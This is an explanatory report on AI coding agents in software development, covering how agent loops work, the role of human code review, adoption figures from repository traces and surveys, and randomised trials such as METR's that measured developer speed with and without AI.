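# AI coding agents in software development: adoption, productivity, and how much of the code developers still see

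## How coding agents work and what developers see of their output

A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read and edit files and run commands, repeating these steps until a task is done. A developer describes the task in ordinary language and gets back a change to the code, usually with tests that the agent has already run. Well-known examples are Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI), Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

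GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, launched Copilot in June 2022. It was then an autocomplete tool that suggested the next lines while the developer typed. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) dates the mainstream use of agents from the introduction of Claude Code in February 2025. It credits a more reliable model, which Anthropic released that November, with speeding up adoption.

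A developer using autocomplete sees every line as it goes in, while one using an agent may first see the code as a finished change of several hundred lines, or read only a summary of it. How much this matters depends on what reading the code used to do for a project, which is easier to understand by looking at how hand-written changes reach users.

### One change, from request to release

Suppose customers of a small web shop keep forgetting their passwords, and the shop has no way to reset them. Someone opens an issue (an entry in the project's task list) asking for a password-reset page, and a developer takes it on.

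The shop's code sits in a repository, a collection of plain-text files and the history of every change to them. The developer starts a branch, a separate line of work where she can change the code without disrupting her colleagues. She will probably change four or five files, including one for the form, one for the code that creates a single-use link and emails it, and one for the database table that stores the links. She also writes tests, short programs that run the code and check what happens. One test checks that a new link works, and another checks that a link from the day before no longer does.

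At sensible stopping points, she records a commit, which is a bundle of related changes with a short description. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) calls commits the fundamental units of version control, since each one is a change the team can reverse. A diff shows which lines a change adds and removes. Her colleagues will mostly read the diff rather than the rest of the shop's code.

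When the page works, she opens a pull request, a proposal to add her branch to the main code. In code review, a colleague then reads the diff, comments on particular lines, asks for changes and eventually approves it. Practice varies between companies. In a book chapter on its procedure, Google describes three approvals: one from any engineer who finds the code correct and understandable, one from an owner of that part of the codebase, and one from someone qualified in the programming language's style. Usually one person gives all three. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed the logs of about 9 million changes at Google from 2014 to 2016 and found that the median change altered 24 lines and the median review took under four hours from start to finish.

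At the web shop, the reviewer notices that the new page shows "no such account" when someone enters an unknown email address. A stranger could use that to find out who shops there. Every test passes because nobody thought to write one for this. The developer changes the message and adds the missing test, the reviewer approves, and she merges the branch into the main code. Some days later the team packages the main code as a release, with a version number and a list of changes, and customers can reset their passwords.

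### The agent loop

An autocomplete tool sends the text around the cursor to a model and displays what comes back. An agent calls the model over and over, and between calls it acts on the developer's files. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the mechanism for OpenAI's Codex. For the password-reset page it would run roughly like this:

1. The program assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the tools on offer (a command line, for instance, or web search), the rules on permissions, the location of the project folder and the developer's request.
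2. The model produces either a message to the developer or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in the project.
3. If it is a tool call, the program executes it and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
4. The program calls the model again with the longer prompt. The next tool call may open the sign-in page, the one after that may edit a file, and a later one may run the tests. If a test fails, the error text goes into the prompt and the model's next output can be a correction.
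5. When the model produces a message in place of a tool call, the loop stops and the developer can type again.

In Bolin's example, a user asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's introductory file. The agent's first tool call prints the file, and the turn ends with a one-sentence message saying that the diagram is there. A single turn may contain hundreds of tool calls.

Some details of this design affect how much a person can follow. The closing message signals the end of the turn, but as Bolin points out, the main product is often the code that the agent has written or edited on the machine, so a developer who reads only the message sees a description of the work. The model's reasoning between tool calls is sent as a short plain-text summary and an encrypted field, so only the summary is readable. Every model also has a context window, a limit on how much text one call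 can take in. When a long session exceeds a set threshold, Codex replaces the accumulated history with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted, and continues from that list.

The prompt also includes the permission rules. They state which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask before running a command. Codex backs them with a sandbox, a restricted environment, but Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool. Tools the developer connects from elsewhere must provide their own safeguards.

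### The same change with three kinds of tool

Demirer and colleagues sort the tools into three generations, and the table uses the password-reset page to illustrate each one. A synchronous agent works on the developer's machine while she follows and steers it. An asynchronous agent works on a task alone, usually on a remote machine, and returns a finished change.

| Step | Autocomplete | Synchronous agent | Asynchronous agent |
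|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | Opens a file and types | Types a request in the editor or terminal | Assigns the issue to the agent, or types the task on a website |
| Writing the code | Types the code; sees each suggestion in place; accepts or ignores it | Types corrections; sees edits as they happen; approves the proposed changes | Types nothing; need not watch; approves nothing yet |
| Testing | Types the test command; sees the result | Sees the agent run tests and retry; approves commands where the settings require it | Sees the outcome later, with the finished change |
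| Commit | Writes the description and records it | Records it, perhaps with a summary from the agent | Sees commits that the agent has already made |
| Pull request | Opens it | Opens it, perhaps with a description from the agent | Gets a notice that a draft is ready |
| Review | A colleague reads the diff and approves | A colleague reads the diff and approves | She reads the diff, asks for revisions or approves; a colleague may read it too |
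| Merge and release | She merges; the team releases | She merges; the team releases | She or a colleague merges; the team releases |

Autocomplete changes only the row on writing code. The developer still decides which file to open and what to do next, and a suggestion enters the project when she accepts it. She can accept one without reading it properly, but it will almost certainly have appeared on her screen.

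The synchronous agent takes over the typing and much of the navigation. It can open files the developer has never looked at and change several of them for one request. Demirer and colleagues describe careful use, in which the developer monitors the agent, reviews intermediate results and approves the proposed changes. Many products also offer an auto-accept setting that lets edits or commands go through without individual approval, and a developer who habitually presses "yes" to everything gets the same effect. In both cases, the row in the table overstates what the developer checks.

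GitHub introduced its asynchronous agent on 19 May 2025. A developer assigns it an issue as she would to a colleague. The agent starts a virtual machine in the cloud, finds the relevant code, makes edits, runs tests and adds commits to a draft pull request. GitHub notifies her when it finishes. In *Is AI Making Coders Obsolete?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Ryan Salva, a Google director who earlier led the Copilot team at GitHub, says that a developer who prompts an agent at her laptop watches the changes "in a fairly tight loop", while one who uses autonomous agents "might come back later and inspect the output". He adds that some of those jobs are so large that reading every line is impractical.

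This moves the first human reading of the code to a later point. When a person writes the reset page, they know the code before the reviewer opens it, so two people have read it by the time it is merged. When an asynchronous agent writes the page, the developer who assigned the task is the first reader. If the team counts her approval as the review, only one person has read the code before the merge, or no one has if she relied on the summary and the passing tests.

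The two kinds of agent overlap. Codex and Claude Code can both work either way, and Demirer and colleagues say the practical difference is the size of the task and how closely the developer supervises. A researcher can therefore infer little from a product's name about how much of the agent's output its users saw.

### What reading the code has been for

Google's chapter names six benefits of code review. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), which argues against compulsory human review, lists four purposes: finding defects, enforcing style, transferring knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. For judging agents, it is more useful to consider all reading of code, by the author as well as the reviewer, and the four jobs it does: finding faults, keeping a working knowledge of the system, spreading that knowledge through the team, and making someone answerable for the change.

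Finding faults is the obvious purpose of code review, but reviewers have been worse at it than they hoped. Bacchelli and Bird studied review at Microsoft in 2012 for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*. Of the 873 programmers and testers who answered their survey, 44 per cent ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, more than chose any other reason. The researchers also sorted 570 review comments by hand. Only 14 per cent concerned a defect, and most of those were small errors of logic; five comments were about security. Remarks on readability, coding practice and unused code were twice as common as those on defects. Counting comments misses the faults that never reach the reviewer, and Google's chapter argues that authors take more care when they know someone will look. Even so, human review was already a weak way to catch deep mistakes before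 agents arrived.

Bacchelli and Bird attribute the weakness to the difficulty of understanding code. Reviewers told them that the hardest part was working out what a change was for, and 91 per cent of respondents said that unfamiliar files take longer to review. 82 per cent said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mainly because it goes deeper. Finding faults therefore draws on the second job, as when the reviewer in the web shop caught the "no such account" message because he knew what the sign-in code was supposed to hide.

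That second job maintains comprehension, a developer's ability to say what is in the code, what it does and how a change would alter it. Google's chapter ranks comprehension above correctness as a benefit of review, because people read code many more times than they write it. The early employee who introduced review at Google told Sadowski and colleagues that the main aim was to force developers to write code others could understand, and that finding bugs was welcome but secondary. These are the company's own accounts of its motives. Neither they nor the Microsoft study measured how much developers learn from writing code themselves, which there was little reason to measure when authors normally wrote their own code. That gap matters with agents, because if developers got most of their knowledge from writing the code, they now have to get far more of it from reading the agent's diff than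 they once did from reading diffs.

Spreading the knowledge protects a project against the departure of the one person who understands it. One Microsoft manager spoke of grooming "backup developers" for such areas. At Google, Sadowski and colleagues counted the files that each developer had edited or reviewed, and the total was clearly larger than the number she had edited. A file that someone has opened in review is not yet a file that she knows, so the count gives an upper limit. They also found that developers in their first year get more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving ones, which fits the idea that review teaches newcomers. The cost was an average of 3.2 hours a week per developer, about 8 per cent of a 40-hour week. (Monperrus cites the same study for a share of 10 to 15 per cent.)

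Monperrus thinks agents can do this job better, by generating explanations and up-to-date documentation whenever a change merges. He concedes that colleagues may talk informally less often, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for it. Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) doubt that explanations are enough. One wrote, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it". These are opinions from online discussions, so they are better evidence of what developers worry about than of what happens on their teams.

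Ownership leads to the last job, answerability. Monperrus leaves it out of his list of goals, although he keeps human approval for regulated code where a named person must bear legal responsibility. When the reset page leaks customers' addresses, someone has to explain how the flaw got through and fix it. Previously, the author and the reviewer had both put their names to the code. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), which draws on interviews with engineers, describes this shared accountability as a kind of social contract. When a language model did the reviewing, the engineers felt answerable to their own standards and no longer to their peers.

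*Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) also argues that a tool cannot bear responsibility. When an AI system reviews a pull request, the developer may remain formally accountable for judgements she did not make, and some respondents already spoke of having to "review the AI review". When an agent writes the change, it is also less clear who is accountable for it. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), it may be the person who wrote the prompt, the one who submitted the pull request or the maintainer who accepted it. Ververs and colleagues nevertheless found that accountability rested firmly with humans in the writings of four early adopters in 2025, and still fundamentally did in their 2026 survey, even as agents took on more of the work. However, developers can accept responsibility for code without having read it.

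### Three questions about agents

People arguing about coding agents often conflate three questions: whether developers produce code faster, whether they produce more useful software, and whether people still oversee it.

At the web shop, faster coding, benefit to customers and effective oversight can occur in any combination. Suppose an agent delivers the reset page in twenty minutes where a developer would have needed a day, but the pull request waits a week for a reviewer, so customers get the page hardly any sooner. The reviewer then reads the summary, sees that the tests pass and merges the page with the "no such account" message still in it. Another developer might watch every edit and spot the message, but finish no faster than she would have by hand.

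Speed is the easiest of the three to measure, by timing tasks or counting commits. Measuring usefulness requires later evidence, such as releases and the number of people who use them. Gains in speed and usefulness can differ widely. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the three generations of tools together raised commits by about 180 per cent and releases by about 30 per cent.

Oversight means that a person can notice and understand what an agent writes or does, and can stop or correct it. Output figures measure almost none of this, as the model Demirer and colleagues build for their own data shows. At the stages of work where an agent produces code for human review, they write the usable output as min(*a*, *φh*), where *a* is the amount the agent generates, *h* is the effort people put into reviewing it, and *φ* is the amount one unit of review effort can clear. If *φh* is the smaller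 term, extra code from the agent waits for review. If *φ* rises, the same reviewers clear more. Demirer and colleagues treat *φ* as a measure of the AI's quality, reasoning that better code needs less checking. But reviewers who check less would also clear more code per hour, and a count of merged pull requests cannot distinguish the two cases.

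## Usage traces, surveys and company figures: how widespread agents are and what users report

Published figures for the adoption of coding agents in 2026 range from 22 to 90 per cent. Much of the difference comes from what each source counts. Researchers who look for traces of agents in public code count projects, while surveys count developers, who often volunteer to respond. Companies tend to publish the share of their code that AI wrote, which readers often mistake for a measure of speed.

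### Traces in public repositories

Unlike autocomplete suggestions, which leave no trace in a project's history, agents often leave several. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) used these traces to estimate adoption across GitHub. If the developer at the web shop works with Claude Code, her repository may contain a file named CLAUDE.md, with notes for the agent on how the project is organised and how to run its tests. Commits that the agent helped to write may end with a line crediting Claude as co-author. If she assigns an issue to Copilot's agent instead, the new branch's name will begin with "copilot/". Some agents also work through their own GitHub accounts.

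Robbes and colleagues compiled 196 of these signs for 63 agents. Nearly half are file names, and most of the others involve authorship. To check for false positives, they sampled about 400 each of flagged files, commits and pull requests, and two of the researchers checked each item. They found no clear false positives among the files, eight among the commits and one among the pull requests. Another 19 commits were doubtful, mostly small fixes such as those prompted by code review.

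Missed use is harder to measure, because developers can hide that they used an agent. Claude Code has a setting that keeps its name out of commits. Codex marks the branch and the pull request, but users can change the branch prefix. Some developers keep the agent's configuration files on their own machines. The researchers detect some of these developers by reading each project's .gitignore, which lists files to leave out of the shared repository. Anyone who removes the co-author line and commits no configuration file looks in the data like someone who writes code by hand. The study does not cover private repositories, where companies keep most of their code.

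The sample consists of public projects with at least ten stars (a star is roughly a GitHub user's bookmark), 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and some activity in the previous three months. The team left out forks, which are copies of other projects, and ended up with 128,018 projects. On 21 February 2026, 12.08 per cent of them had traces of an agent in their files. Among the remaining projects, a search of commits and pull requests since January 2025 turned up traces in 11.51 per cent. Together that makes:

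12.08% + 11.51% × (100% − 12.08%) = 22.20%

If the high estimate of 28.66 per cent is correct, the search of commits and pull requests found only about 61 per cent of the adopting projects that had no telltale file (10.12 of 16.58 percentage points). A miss rate that high is believable because the traces are easy to remove. By the end of May, the researchers' updated estimate had risen by more than nine points in fourteen weeks, to between 31.63 and 38.23 per cent.

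The February estimate leaves out projects started after the researchers downloaded their list in August 2025, which biases it downward because younger projects adopted agents more often. The method also biases the estimate upward by counting a project as an adopter if it has even one trace. A configuration file that one contributor tried out and forgot counts as much as a year of daily use.

Adoption is broad, apart from the tilt towards younger projects. Robbes and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find that large, mature projects adopted agents about as often as small, immature ones. Adopters also included established organisations and spanned many programming languages and subjects. A sizeable share of them used agents throughout their work, a few of them extremely heavily. Agent-assisted commits were larger than those people wrote alone, and most added features or fixed bugs.

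*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) analysed 25,264 pull requests that Copilot, Codex and Claude Code produced in 2,361 popular repositories between May and July 2025. The median repository had only one or two of these pull requests, but the average was nearly eleven, so a small group of repositories accounted for much of the total. In 42 per cent of the projects, fewer than one in twenty contributors were involved in an agent's pull request.

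Raida also reports that small projects (one to five contributors) involve a far larger share of their people than projects with sixteen or more. The two groups barely overlap, with a Cliff's delta of 0.997, where 1 would mean that every small project ranked above every large one. Much of this difference probably follows from team size alone. Every project in the data set has at least one agent pull request, which someone usually handled, and one person is at least 20 per cent of a team of five or fewer but at most about 6 per cent of a team of sixteen or more. The typical number of agent pull requests barely differed between small and large projects, which fits better with Robbes and colleagues' finding that size matters little.

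Most commonly, one developer reviewed the agent's work in these pull requests, changed it, or did both. It was comparatively rare for several people to be involved, so many of these changes seem to have had only one human reader. However, the data come from the first months of asynchronous agents and from open-source projects, some of which have only one active developer anyway.

### What developers report in surveys

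Surveys can cover work on private code, which trace studies miss, but their results depend on who chooses to answer. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs the best-known one every year. In its 2025 survey, 31 per cent of respondents used AI agents at work. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) puts the share at 59 per cent in late April 2026, with daily use up from 14 to 37 per cent.

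The April figures come from a quick survey of 1,100 people, and some of the details are uncertain. The share using no AI technology also rose, from 14 to 21 per cent, so either opinion was polarising or the two samples were made up differently. The breakdown by job title rests on small groups. Software architects had the highest share of daily users, at 52 per cent, but their percentages are consistent with a group of only 27 respondents. The shares for individual products are unreliable, since the post puts GitHub Copilot at 61 per cent in its text and 41 per cent in its chart description.

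Of the same respondents, 63 per cent said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60 per cent said they blocked agents from making system changes without approval. These answers describe settings and intentions, which developers can undermine by approving requests out of habit.

Stack Overflow opened its full 2026 survey in June with *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open for human developers only* (2026), which asked readers to share the survey however they liked. By 5 August it had 30,903 valid responses from 169 countries, and 17,464 respondents (57 per cent) had answered the question on AI use. Libnanews' *Developers* reports that 65.9 per cent of those who answered used coding assistants or agents and 62.5 per cent used general chat tools. Respondents could choose more than one answer. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that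 17.2 per cent used no AI tools.

The 65.9 per cent combines autocomplete with agents, so it sets an upper limit on the share using agents alone. Respondents may also define "agent" differently from researchers. *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」 Stack Overflow調査が映す“定番回帰”とAIとの距離感*, a Japanese news report on the survey from @IT, reports that 70 per cent turn to AI agents when they first tackle a technical problem. That is higher than the 65.9 per cent for autocomplete and agents combined, so either different people answered the two questions or many of them call an ordinary chatbot an agent.

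Comparisons with earlier years are also difficult because Stack Overflow changed its question. Until 2025, it asked whether people used AI tools in their development process. In 2026 it asked about AI tools or agents "in your role at work" and had people tick the kinds they used, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). The headline figure of 84 per cent in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) included people who only planned to use AI. Actual users made up 78.5 per cent, against about 83 per cent in 2026. Most of the growth since 2025 therefore seems to come from people moving from earlier tools to agents, and much less from new users. Among daily users, 31 per cent spend at least four hours a day with AI tools, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout*.

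Nearly half of the 2026 respondents said they trusted AI when they could verify its work, while only 6.6 per cent trusted it with important decisions. When judging AI-generated code or technical answers, 78.7 per cent considered it important or very important to see the sources. Stack Overflow has a stake in that last result, because its business is supplying technical answers that people can trace. These answers do not show how often people verify AI's work.

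Survey respondents also reported which programs they use. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's editor, fell from 75.9 per cent in 2025 to 70.9 per cent, and Claude Code reached 65.5 per cent among coding agents, according to the Italian technology site ilsoftware.it, which cites another outlet. The site cautions that the survey answers do not measure time spent in each program. Someone who now opens the editor only to compare two versions of a file would still count as a user. @IT gives lower figures for agents, with 45 per cent using Anthropic's and 32 per cent using OpenAI's. Claude Code is one of Anthropic's agents, so its share could not exceed the company's if both percentages had the same base.

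JetBrains (2026), which sells code editors and its own AI coding tools, finds much higher use. It surveyed more than 10,000 professional developers in January 2026 and more than 15,000 between May and July. In the second survey, 90 per cent used an agent at work at least weekly and 68 per cent used one daily, according to @IT's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地 プロフェッショナル開発者1万5000人に聞いた*. Since January, Claude Code's share had risen from 18 to 39 per cent and Codex's from 3 to 16 per cent. GitHub Copilot's share was 21 per cent, down from 29 per cent a year before.

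Stack Overflow surveyed developers in the same summer and got a lower figure than JetBrains, 65.9 per cent against 90, even though its category was broader. Differences between the samples explain at least part of the gap. JetBrains counts only professional developers and describes its surveys as globally representative. Stack Overflow lets anyone respond and recruits mostly through its own site, blog and mailing list. Developers who now put their questions to an agent have less reason to visit Stack Overflow, so its sample may lean towards people who use agents less. By mid-2026 most professional developers were probably using agents at work, but the share could be nearer six in ten or nine in ten, depending on which sample is more representative.

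These figures are consistent with the estimate that agents had left traces in about a third of public projects by May. A developer who uses an agent every day at work may never work on an open-source project, and one who maintains an old library at weekends may do so without an agent.

### What a share of AI-written code measures

In April 2026, Google reported how much of its code comes from AI, and Anthropic did the same in June in *When AI builds itself*. Uber described its use of agents in a technical note in August. Two surveys asked developers for their own estimates. @IT's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？* reports the estimates from the JetBrains survey of May to July. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) covers the other survey, by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code.

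| Who reports it | What the percentage counts | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2026 | Code written by AI | 75% | Company's statement |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Merged code written by Claude | Over 80% | Company's statement |
| Uber, August 2026 (from Libnanews) | Requests for changes attributed to agents | Over 70% | Company's statement |
| JetBrains, May–July 2026 (from @IT) | Code fully generated by agents in the past month | 47% on average | Estimates by developers |
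| Sonar, January 2026 (from @IT) | Code generated or assisted by AI | 42% | Estimates by developers |

Google and Anthropic sell the models whose use they report, and none of the three company figures comes from an outside audit. A bigger problem is that the rows measure different things. Uber counts change requests, which may alter one line or a thousand. Libnanews points out that Uber's 70 per cent figure therefore does not mean that AI writes 70 per cent of the company's code or does 70 per cent of the work.

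The developers' estimates also have problems. JetBrains asked developers what share of their code agents wrote, what share they wrote themselves with AI assistance and what share they wrote without it. They answered each question by choosing a bracket, such as 21 to 40 per cent, and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. The averages are 47, 38 and 27 per cent, which add up to 112. Scaling them to total 100 puts the agents' share at about 42 per cent. Sonar's figure is the same, but it also includes code that developers wrote with AI assistance. On that wider definition, the JetBrains figure would be about 76 per cent. Sonar surveyed only people who had used AI at work in the past year, so its figure should be the higher of the two, other things being equal. Its survey appeared in January, before much of the year's growth in agent use, which may explain part of the difference.

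Developers varied widely around the average. About 22 per cent told JetBrains that agents generated more than four-fifths of their code, and 21 per cent said they wrote nothing without AI help. Developers whose main language was Go, JavaScript or TypeScript attributed 54 to 55 per cent of their code to agents, while those working in C and C++ still wrote 38 per cent by hand. Experienced developers delegated more. A quarter of those with six or more years of experience handed over more than four-fifths of their code, compared with 18 per cent of those with one or two years. So the developers who delegate most often learned to write and read code before agents existed. A usage survey cannot show whether they will keep that ability while writing so little.

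Even an exact count of AI-written code would measure only the amount of text. A developer who used to write 100 lines a day might still write 100 while an agent adds 400 lines of tests, error handling and small tools that nobody would have bothered to write before. AI would then write 80 per cent of the code without reducing the amount she writes. The extra lines may be valuable or clutter. The larger commits that Robbes and colleagues found could indicate either, and so could the gap that Demirer and colleagues estimated between the rise in commits and the much smaller rise in releases.

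A line count also gives easy and hard lines equal weight. At the web shop, the agent might write the whole form, the database table and the email template, while the developer changes one line so that the page no longer reveals whether an address has an account. Her share of the lines is negligible, although it is the part that protects the customers. A good change can also remove code, which adds little or nothing to its author's count.

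Anthropic's percentage also doesn't measure how much of the code anyone read, or how carefully. @IT reports that 96 per cent of Sonar's respondents did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, while only 48 per cent always checked it before committing. Sonar sells a product for people in that position, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the gap. But it is believable that fewer developers always check the code than distrust it, because they were admitting to a lapse of their own.

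### Reported gains and why they can be modest

JetBrains published a further report in November 2026, based on answers from 28,945 developers. According to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, a Chinese news report, 76 per cent of those who regularly use AI said they coded faster. Fifty-eight per cent said they spent more time reviewing what AI produced, and 42 per cent said they spent more time correcting or rewriting it. At least a third of these users therefore reported both faster coding and more reviewing. The percentages do not show how much faster anyone became or how much of the gain went into the extra checking.

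Among developers with one or two years of experience, 60 per cent thought AI's solutions were better than their own, compared with 47 per cent of those with sixteen years or more. Forty-six per cent of respondents felt less ownership of their code, although they may still be responsible for it.

Organisations disagree even more than individuals. In an August 2026 McKinsey survey, cited in a paper from that November, 25 per cent of organisations reported a twofold or greater improvement and 30 per cent reported a reduction. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it had more reason to look for improvements than reductions. But the answers depend on what each organisation chose to measure, and two with the same experience could give opposite answers if one counts pull requests and the other counts finished projects.

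The contrast between AI's share of code and its effect on speed is sharpest at Anthropic, because both figures concern the same company. It attributed more than 80 per cent of its merged code to Claude in May 2026. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety and capability document released with the model in September, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI.

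An agent can write most of the code and still make a developer only modestly faster. Suppose the web shop's next feature, a gift-voucher page, would take ten hours by hand. Writing code would take four hours, and the other six would go on working out what the shop needs, understanding the existing checkout, testing, and answering the reviewer. An agent now writes 80 per cent of the code ten times as fast, which cuts 3.2 hours of writing to about 20 minutes. The developer spends an extra hour instructing the agent and checking the result. The page then takes just over eight hours, so she is about 23 per cent faster. If instructing and checking took nearly three extra hours, she would save no time, even though the agent still wrote 80 per cent of the code.

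In general, let *w* be the share of the original time that went on writing code, *s* the share of that writing that passes to the agent, and *k* how many times faster the agent does it. Let *r* be the added time for instructing and checking, as a fraction of the original total. Then

new time ÷ old time = 1 − *ws*(1 − 1/*k*) + *r*

In the example, *w* = 0.4, *s* = 0.8, *k* = 10 and *r* = 0.1, which gives 0.812. If the agent were instantaneous and its work needed no checking, with *s* still at 0.8, the total time would halve only if 0.8*w* reached 0.5, so writing would have to take up at least 62.5 per cent of the original work. Few developers are likely to spend that much of their time writing. Robbes and colleagues summarise a study in which programmers using Copilot's autocomplete spent 14 per cent of their time writing new code and 22 per cent evaluating suggestions. Those programmers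 already had AI help, so the 14 per cent is only a rough guide to *w*.

The formula also assumes that agents save time only on writing code. Uber uses them to review code, handle failed tests, analyse alerts and carry out maintenance, and savings there could push the total well beyond the limit in the example. A developer can also do other work while an asynchronous agent runs, so her own hours on the task may fall a good deal even if the customer waits just as long for the page. However, the formula treats every line from the agent as one the developer would otherwise have written, so *s* overstates the work agents replace when they produce code that nobody would have written by hand.

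To find out which of these effects dominates, researchers have to time work done with and without AI. Developers' impressions are a poor substitute. In one randomised trial, developers who believed AI had made them faster were actually slower with it.

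## Randomised trials of working speed

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, ran the trial in which developers misjudged their own speed. It then ran a larger experiment with newer tools. The results suggest a speed-up, but METR does not trust them because many developers would no longer agree to do half their work without AI.

### What random assignment does

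Suppose the web shop tries to find out whether its agent saves time by comparing tasks developers did with the agent against tasks they did by hand. Developers probably give the agent the routine jobs and keep the awkward ones. Routine jobs take less time anyway, so the agent would seem to save time even if it didn't. Comparing developers who use the agent with those who don't has a similar flaw, because developers who take up a new tool early may already be faster than their colleagues.

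If a coin flip decides which tasks may use AI, easy and awkward jobs land on both sides in roughly equal measure. Some imbalance remains by luck, but it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Any other difference in average time comes from the permission to use AI. (Developers with permission can still work by hand, so a trial of this kind measures the effect of having the tool available.)

Researchers can randomise either people or tasks. If they randomise people, differences in skill between the groups add noise, so the trial needs many participants. If they randomise tasks, each developer works both with and without AI and serves as her own comparison, so a small group can be enough. However, she must agree in advance to do about half the tasks without AI. Randomisation also cannot correct for tasks she never submits to the trial.

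### Early trials of autocomplete

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) recruited freelance developers through the website Upwork and asked them all to write the same small web server. Those with GitHub Copilot finished 56 per cent faster, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 21 to 89 per cent, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, the paper on METR's first trial, that the server was very basic and that the model had probably seen a lot of similar code in training.

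Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) ran three field experiments in real workplaces with 4,867 developers. Access to Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26 per cent, and less experienced developers gained more. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites company figures from the same line of research, in which weekly pull requests rose by 13 to 22 per cent at Microsoft and 8 to 9 per cent at Accenture. Becker and colleagues object that pull request counts can rise without more work getting done, because developers can split the same work into smaller pieces.

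These trials provide little evidence about agents. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that both tested the first generation of tools, which complete code or answer questions.

### METR's 2025 trial

METR wanted real tasks and a measure developers could not inflate. It recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour for work they already wanted to do on those projects. On average, they had spent five years on their project and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 23,000 stars and 1.1 million lines of code, and generally had high standards for contributions.

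Developers listed real issues from their projects, such as bug reports and feature requests, and split any that would take more than about two hours. They estimated how long each issue would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for that issue. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none; when it was prohibited, they could not use any generative AI, including autocomplete. They usually recorded their screens, submitted a pull request, dealt with the reviewer's comments and reported the time they had spent. Because they had defined the tasks before randomisation, they could not improve their results by splitting tasks afterwards.

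Most of the developers used Cursor, a code editor with an agent and a chat window, and ran it with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They used Cursor's agent on 55 per cent of the tasks where they could use AI, and its chat on 48 per cent. The trial therefore tested early synchronous agents alongside older tools.

METR estimated the effect with a regression:

log *T* = *α* + *β*·AI + *δ*·log *F* + *ε*

Here *T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer had permission to use AI and 0 if not, *F* is her advance estimate of the time without AI, and *ε* is everything else that affected the time. Including *F* removes much of the noise from mixing long and short tasks. It introduces no bias, because she made the estimate before the coin flip. The percentage change in task time is *e*^*β* − 1.

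The developers finished 136 tasks with AI available and 110 without. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The raw averages differ by 34 per cent, but the tasks with AI available were by chance slightly bigger. Developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. The 19 per cent estimate comes from a regression that adjusts for this difference.

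### The gap between belief and measurement

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their task times by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut them by 20 per cent, which was 39 percentage points off METR's measurement. Outside experts were further off. On average, 34 economists predicted a cut of 39 per cent and 54 machine learning specialists predicted 38 per cent.

The developers overestimated how much time AI would save overall, but they were roughly right about which tasks would take longer and which suited AI. Their forecast and actual times had a correlation of about 0.6. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving fell.

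Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, says in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not fully explain the gap. One possibility is that developers mistake ease for speed. One participant said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and 69 per cent kept using Cursor after the trial. Another is that they forget idle time. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* describes opening social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it finished, though much less so during the trial. The screen recordings show somewhat more idle time with AI.

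### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues used recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks to examine 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They consider five likely. One is over-optimism, which helps explain why developers kept using a tool that slowed them down when they were free to stop. Another is that the developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The slowdown was greater on the kinds of task in which they rated themselves expert.

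The projects were also difficult for the models. In large files, AI sometimes edited parts unrelated to the request. It lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line has to stay because older versions depend on it. Its output was also unreliable: developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of Cursor's suggestions, and 56 per cent of developers said they often had to make major changes to AI-generated code.

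With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4 per cent waiting for it. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code. The 19 per cent figure therefore comes from developers who checked the code closely. Developers who read less might have finished sooner, but any resulting problems would show up only partly in task time.

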